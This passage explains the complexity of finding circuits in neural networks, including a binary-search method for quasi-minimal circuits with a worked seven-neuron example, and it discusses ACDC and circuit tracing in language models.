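Since the search for minimal circuits may be intractable, Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker target. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, meaning a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. Their algorithm finds one by binary search:

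1. Arrange all n neurons in some order of removal.
2. Label the whole network "yes", because it gives the right output, and the empty network "no".
3. Remove neurons up to the point halfway between the "yes" and the "no", run what is left, and label it according to whether the output is still right.
4. Repeat between the latest "yes" and "no" until they differ by one neuron. The "yes" is the circuit, and that neuron is its breaking point.

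For the seven-neuron network and the order p, q, s, r, t, input, output, the search takes three runs.

| Run | Neurons removed | Right output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, s | yes |
| 2 | p, q, s, r, t | no |
| 3 | p, q, s, r | no |

The search returns the input, r, t and the output, with r as the breaking point. For n neurons, it takes about log₂ n runs after the first one, which records the correct output. With 10,000 neurons, that is 14 runs, compared with up to 50 million for removing them one at a time. If the circuit has to work on a list of inputs, each step takes one run per input. The same search works for patching, except that it starts with no neurons patched and adds them.

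The size of the resulting circuit depends on the order. If r comes first, the search returns all seven neurons. One can use gradients to put the neurons that seem least important first, but this does not guarantee a small circuit.

The definition is easy to satisfy. If the output neuron comes first in the order, the search can return the whole network with the output neuron as its breaking point, which is correct but useless. Protecting the output neuron from removal prevents this, but removing everything else may still leave the right output, and then the search has no failing case to start from.

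Removing a breaking point is also guaranteed to break only its circuit, not the full network. In the running example on input (1, 1, 1), removing neuron a breaks the circuit that uses it, but the full network keeps its output because b still fires. Switching off a behaviour therefore requires an ablation or a necessary circuit, both of which are hard to find.

It is not known whether one can find quasi-minimal circuits for all inputs in polynomial time. The binary search does not extend to this case, because even checking whether a given circuit agrees with its network on every input is coNP-hard.

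Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easier still. An algorithm can run the network on examples with and without the concept, then keep the neurons whose activation reaches a threshold on every example with the concept and on none without it. These neurons correlate with the concept but may not affect the output. Each neuron's effect can be tested by silencing it, and the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

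### Circuits in language models

Researchers looking for circuits in language models rarely demand an exact match or the smallest circuit. ACDC (2023), a well-known heuristic by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, goes through a model's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many components at once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku one prompt at a time, using a substitute model built from learned features instead of neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

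ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it cannot solve the NP-hard versions of the problem in general unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. In their view, this also explains why its circuits can contain superfluous parts, fail outside the test data, and vary with the task and settings. In the seven-neuron network, for example, superfluous parts survive because removing any one neuron changes the output, so a single pass keeps all seven regardless of the order in which it tests them.

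They also argue that the gap between local and global queries partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail on other inputs. One can explain the failure without complexity theory, since neuron a gives the wrong output on (1, 0, 1) however one found it. The theorem shows that searching directly for a circuit that works on all inputs is even harder.

The hardness results carry over to transformers when the units are single neurons, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. Many circuit searches use larger units, such as attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The hardness results concern how difficulty grows with network size, so they do not show that searching a network of this fixed size is hard, although trying all 2^144 subsets of heads is infeasible.

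Researchers also usually accept a circuit whose output is close to the model's. This doesn't remove the worst-case hardness. The networks in the proofs output only 0 or 1, so any tolerance below 1 still requires an exact match. Tolerance may help on real models, whose outputs change more gradually.

Finding circuits could be easier in trained networks than in the networks used in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence suggests otherwise, since different heuristics often find different circuits and many of those circuits are unfaithful. That evidence is weak, though, because a poor heuristic would fail in the same way on an easy problem, and some behaviours may have no small circuit. Redundancy could help, since a heuristic is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many. But two runs may then return different circuits, as with a and b on (1, 1, 1), and sufficiency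 alone gives no reason to prefer one as the explanation.
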